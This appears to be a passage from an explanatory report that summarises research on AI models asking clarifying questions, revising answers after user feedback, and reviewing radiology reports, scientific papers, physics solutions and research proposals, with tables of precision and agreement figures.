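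Questions that the user can't answer take up time and barely improve the result. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues left answerability out of the training, success fell to 24.4%, barely above the result with no questions. A person who reports a bug can paste an error message or give a version number, but probably can't describe the order in which the program's components run. Even the fully trained model's questions were answerable only 37% of the time, judged by whether the full report contained the answer. A real user might know more or less than the report contains.

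#### When the user objects to the answer

Users also supply information when they say what is wrong with a draft. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had two models revise answers with and without such feedback. On answers with planted errors, feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86.3% to 95.6% for the larger model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for the smaller. On answers from real conversations, the shares rose from 70% to 89% and from 26% to 53%. These second results are less certain because the model that judged the fixes agreed only weakly with human annotators on them.

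The researchers then selected the real conversations where only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem. A judge model that had not seen the feedback compared the two revisions and preferred the fixed one in only 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. A second AI review after the user's correction could therefore undo it, unless the reviewer sees what the user said.

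### Good evidence, poor use

A model can receive the right evidence and still fail to fix its answer. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this under generous conditions. Whenever a model got a question wrong, GPT-4.1 mini, which was shown the correct answer and the full solution if there was one, wrote specific advice without giving the answer away. The model could try up to ten times.

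Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four attempts, then levelled off below the level the models would have reached by using all the good advice. On competition mathematics, even the best models stayed 15% to 25% below that level. On multiple-choice questions, a model could have succeeded by never repeating a rejected option, but models often kept returning to the same one or two. Another model examined the problems that two versions of Claude 3.7 never solved and attributed 62.8% to 100% of them, depending on the test, to resistance to feedback. Some of these failures may not be resistance, since a model can accept advice and still be unable to carry it out.

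When the fix itself is easy, the strongest newer models do much better and follow precise feedback almost every time. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write texts that met exact requirements, such as a fixed number of words or certain words in certain places. After each draft, a program listed every remaining violation, and the model could revise up to eight times. GPT-5.6 Sol met all the requirements in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%. The other models ranged from 92.8% down to 17.4%, and when they failed, they often returned an earlier draft word for word. The experiment did not include hard reasoning problems, where the 2025 study found the largest shortfall.

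Showing a small model its failed attempt can make it more likely to repeat the mistake. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), six small models worked as agents that send commands to software tools. Once the transcript contained a failed command and its error message, the models wrote exactly the same command in 19% of cases, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from the models' tendency to copy the command from the transcript, and the error message did little to counteract it. Removing the failed command and keeping a short description of the error might avoid this.

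A revision can also fix everything the feedback mentions but break a requirement that the previous version had met, as *Seq@K* (2026) found. Feedback that lists only the current faults leaves out what already works, so every test has to run again after each repair, including the ones that passed before.

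## How well does AI review work on papers, medical reports and research proposals?

The best AI reviewers criticise scientific papers about as usefully as good human reviewers, but they can miss many errors. They do little better than guessing when they choose between research proposals. No program can grade this kind of work, so most of the evidence comes from experts who read what the models wrote. If errors are rarer in ordinary use than in a test, a reviewer that looked accurate in the test can produce mostly false alarms.

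### When errors are rare

Suppose 2% of medical reports contain an error, and a reviewer flags 90% of the faulty reports and 10% of the sound ones. In 1,000 reports, it flags 18 of the 20 faulty ones and 98 of the 980 sound ones. Only 18 of its 116 warnings, about 16%, are right.

The same calculation is easier to extend as a ratio:

right warnings per false alarm = (faulty reports / sound reports) × (share of faulty reports flagged / share of sound reports flagged)

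In the example, the ratio of correct warnings to false alarms is 20/980 × 0.9/0.1, or about 0.18. A filter that re-examines each warning multiplies this ratio by the share of correct warnings it keeps divided by the share of false alarms it keeps. If it keeps every correct warning and half the false alarms, the ratio doubles.

| Reports with an error | Warnings that are right | Right after a filter removes half the false alarms |
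|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16% | 27% |
| 15% | 61% | 76% |
| 50% | 90% | 95% |

Researchers often test AI reviewers on sets of reports where half contain planted errors, as in the bottom row of the table. In a hospital where errors are rare, a much larger share of the same reviewer's flags would be false alarms.

In *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested three designs of a filter on 1,000 real reports of X-rays, ultrasound, CT and MRI scans. They left out reports that doctors had already marked as wrong, so few errors remained. In the simplest design, OpenAI's o3 read the whole report, found errors and discarded false alarms in one step. In the second, a cheap model first removed everything except the findings and conclusions. The third kept that step but had o3 list possible errors in one call and re-examine them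 in another. Doctors then checked every flagged report.

| Design | Real errors | False alarms | Warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole report, one prompt | 12 | 179 | 6.3% |
| Shortened report, one prompt | 13 | 151 | 7.9% |
| Shortened report, separate filter | 14 | 74 | 15.9% |

The third design had half as many false alarms as the second and still caught every real error that the second caught. It also cost less than the simplest design, at $5.57 per 1,000 reports instead of $9.72. If a radiologist spends a minute on each warning, the total saving is about $497 per 1,000 reports. But five out of six warnings were still false. The choice of model mattered about as much as the filter. With the smaller o4-mini in place of o3, only 8.1% of the third design's warnings were correct.

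It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the filter. The paper reports 88 possible errors reaching the filter and 88 warnings left at the end. If both figures are right, the filter removed nothing, and the gain came from giving the detection step its own prompt.

In a sample of 30 remaining false alarms, 16 were about acceptable wording that meant the same thing, and 13 were about conflicts that the report didn't support. The true precision may be somewhat higher than 15.9%, because the doctors also counted typing errors and anything they couldn't confirm as false alarms. The doctors checked only flagged reports, so nobody knows how many errors all three designs missed. The models also read only the text. If a radiologist overlooked a tumour and wrote a consistent report, the text would contain no sign of the mistake.

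A reviewer's warnings can be much more reliable where errors are common. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, ran DeepSeek-R1 on 800 emergency reports from a Chinese hospital. It found 117 real errors, or about 15 per 100 reports, and 56.5% of its warnings were right. This is close to the middle row of the first table. The reports are described as verified in the abstract but unverified in the methods section. Given the number of errors, probably nobody had checked them yet. The two teams also used different standards, since Shen and colleagues counted spelling and punctuation mistakes as errors.

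In a test with 64 planted errors, DeepSeek-R1 found 84.4% after seeing six example reports, while radiologists in training found about half. More experienced radiologists found 69% to 94%, which was not significantly different from DeepSeek-R1's result.

### Reviewing scientific papers

In peer review, scientists criticise a paper before a journal decides whether to publish it. A criticism can be correct but too trivial to matter, so counting correct criticisms is not enough to judge a reviewer. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and the rest from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The models worked as agents that could open the supplementary files, inspect the submitted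 code and search the web.

The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, how significant the correct ones were on a scale from 0 to 2, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. The last column shows the share of criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well supported.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance | Enough evidence | Good on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
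| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The models made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewers, but their correct criticisms were more often rated significant. On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 clearly beat the best human reviewer, while Claude and Gemini statistically tied with that reviewer. Significance is partly a matter of opinion, though. Two scientists rating the same criticism agreed on its correctness 86% of the time but on its significance only 60% of the time.

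The rules probably helped the models. The models were told to support every point with quotations, and they could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews averaged 8.8. Kim, Yoon and colleagues call the limit a stricter bar for the AI, but a reviewer that submits only its five best points should have a higher average than one that lists everything. The best human reviewers received a total of 544 ratings that were good on all three measures, and GPT-5.2 received 259. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they judged GPT-5.2's to be at least as good as the best human's on 48.6% of papers. For each of the other two models, the figure was a little over 30%.

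#### What the models added

About 26% of the models' criticisms made points that no human reviewer had made. The scientists rated 82% of these criticisms as correct and 48% as good on all three measures. The models had read the manuscripts as first submitted, so this doesn't show how many of the problems they found remained in the published papers.

The scientists most often praised the models for checking statistics and methods, and for reading the submitted code. When reviewing a paper on the quantum physics of solids, GPT-5.2 compared the main equation with the algorithm and the code, and found that readers couldn't tell which version the researchers had used. The scientist who rated this criticism was impressed, and said that regularly reading the code would take too long.

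One model raised 27% of the points made by a human reviewer, about the same as a second human did (26%). All three models together raised 46%. If they had overlapped only by chance, they would have raised about 61% (1 − 0.73³). Panels are therefore limited here too because the models miss many of the same points, and a paper would get many of the same comments three times.

#### Recurring faults

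The scientists made 260 comments about weaknesses in the AI reviews. The most common weakness, with 54 comments, was a lack of knowledge about what is normal in a field. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle-physics paper for omitting details that outsiders would need to reproduce the analysis. The expert replied that CERN, the laboratory behind the experiment, keeps this material internally and doesn't expect authors to publish it. Another 46 comments were about demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope.

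In 37 comments, the scientists objected that a model had marked something as missing when the paper contained it. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of future air pollution in China had not corrected a known bias in its climate models, but the paper described the correction over several lines and gave its equation. Kim, Yoon and colleagues attribute these errors to summarization. When the manuscript, code and other files exceed what the model can process at once, the agent replaces them with a summary, which may omit the relevant passage.

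A filter should be able to catch many of these false alarms. For example, if a reviewer claims that a bias correction is missing, a second step can search the files for one.

Newer models brought little improvement on an automatic version of the test, in which an AI judge applied the scientists' criteria. Claude Opus 4.7 raised 39.0% of the human reviewers' best points, compared with 38.4% for Opus 4.5. The share of its criticisms that met the standard was lower, at 71.5% compared with 75.5%. About 94% of GPT-5.4's criticisms met the standard, but it raised only 27% of the human reviewers' best points. When the team increased the limit from five criticisms to fifteen, GPT-5.4 raised 42% of those points and remained just as precise, so the lower limit had kept it from raising some points it could find.

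### Errors that reviewers miss

Rating a reviewer's criticisms doesn't reveal the errors it missed. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) measured these by planting 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Each error contradicted something elsewhere in the paper. For example, an abstract might claim a 2.5-fold increase in speed while the results still showed a 2.25-fold increase. Alharbi checked that a reviewer could detect each error.

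The two reviewers were Pixtral-Large and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, open-weight models that can read images. Pixtral-Large dates from November 2024 and Qwen2.5-VL is about as old, so both are far behind current models. The table shows the share of errors the two reviewers found.

| Errors and prompt | Pixtral, text only | Pixtral, with figures | Qwen, text only | Qwen, with figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid statistical claims, ordinary prompt | 67% | 71% | 28% | 17% |
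| Contradictory numbers, ordinary prompt | 36% | 20% | 1% | 3% |
| Reversed trends, ordinary prompt | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All errors, ordinary prompt | 18% | 14% | 11% | 6% |
| All errors, prompt to verify | 25% | 25% | 22% | 16% |

With the ordinary prompt, the models found 12.1% of the errors. They did best on statistical claims that contradict themselves within a sentence, such as a "significant" improvement with a p-value of 0.08. They found none of the reversed trends, which a reviewer can catch only by comparing distant parts of the paper. An example is a statement that accuracy falls with depth in a paper whose tables show it rising.

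Explicitly asking the models to check the abstract's numbers against the tables, and the descriptions of figures against the images, raised the overall rate to 22.2%. This prompt nearly describes the planted errors, so someone who doesn't know what is wrong with a paper may gain less. Alharbi used it only on papers with planted errors, so the experiment can't show whether it would produce more false alarms on sound papers, as tougher prompts for self-review tend to do.

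The models detected errors less well when they were given the figures. Neither model reliably checked an error against the figure that contradicted it. Half of the reviews written from text alone described figures that the models had not received.

The models' overall scores did not separate good papers from bad ones. Human reviewers gave an average of 3.4 out of 10 to papers that the conference clearly rejected and 6.8 to those it clearly accepted. When the models read only the text, they gave every group between 7.0 and 7.2. When Qwen acted as an editor and decided which papers to accept, it agreed with the conference 60.6% of the time. Accepting every paper with an average AI score of at least 6 produced the same rate of agreement.

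These results are compatible with those from the *Nature* journals, because a review can contain several good criticisms and still miss most of the errors in a paper. The agents in the *Nature* study were also newer and could use tools, so they would probably find more planted errors than Pixtral and Qwen did. Alharbi didn't give the altered papers to human reviewers, who might have missed many of the errors too.

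### Finding errors by solving the problem again

Some of the best evidence that AI can find experts' mistakes comes from an experiment that wasn't about review. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each with an expert's solution. A typical one would take a leading specialist about a day or less. Astra at first seemed to have got several wrong, but when the team and the experts looked again, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Astra's answers were right in all of these cases. Its final score was 49 out of 50, at an average cost of under $3 per problem.

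Astra had solved the problems without seeing the experts' solutions, so their mistakes couldn't influence it. Where its solution disagreed with theirs, people knew to look for a mistake. Similarly, coding agents found many of the faults in CLEVER's formal specifications by writing their own versions and comparing the two.

As in radiology, errors are rare, so this method needs a very accurate solver. Suppose 3 of the 50 expert solutions are wrong, and the model never repeats an expert's mistake. A model that is right 98% of the time would disagree with about one of the 47 correct solutions and all 3 wrong ones, so about three quarters of the disagreements would be due to an expert's error. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which solved 54% of the problems, would disagree with about 22 correct solutions, and only 12% of the disagreements would be due to an expert's error.

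The method can't catch mistakes that the model and the expert both make. It also works only when a question has a single answer that two people or models can reach independently, and decisions about what research to do rarely have one.

### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to questions such as why defences that pass a test fail against new attacks. Ten researchers in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four reading each one. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

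The test consists of 92 pairs of research proposals. In each pair, one researcher who was strongly confident after the discussion had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. The model has to choose the proposal that the researcher preferred. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

The human figure is an estimate because often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. Baig and colleagues therefore drew one score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the first researcher, and compared the two scores. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

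With only 92 pairs, a score of 60% is weak evidence of skill. If 19 models guessed on every pair, the best of them would also score about 60% on average. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it did more reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it scored the proposals one at a time, which is better evidence that it has some ability.

Fable 5 agreed with the researcher on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. Its overall score implies that it agreed on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, in which both proposals answered the same question. The models were instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but they often did so anyway. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities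 by up to 25 points.

The researchers' preferences are an uncertain standard too. Before the discussion, they agreed with each other on only 53% of comparisons, including those made with low confidence, which is hardly more than chance. The 77% figure covers only pairs where one researcher saw a clear difference. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test measures agreement with experts and can't show which research would have succeeded.

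Models that do well on other tasks can still judge research proposals poorly. Baig and colleagues count Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol among the leading models on general tests of agents, but both scored near chance on judging proposals. Chandra and colleagues noticed a similar weakness in physics. In their experience, agents that calculate almost perfectly still lack physicists' sense of which problems are interesting, and when asked to propose new problems, they focus on details that a person might find dull.
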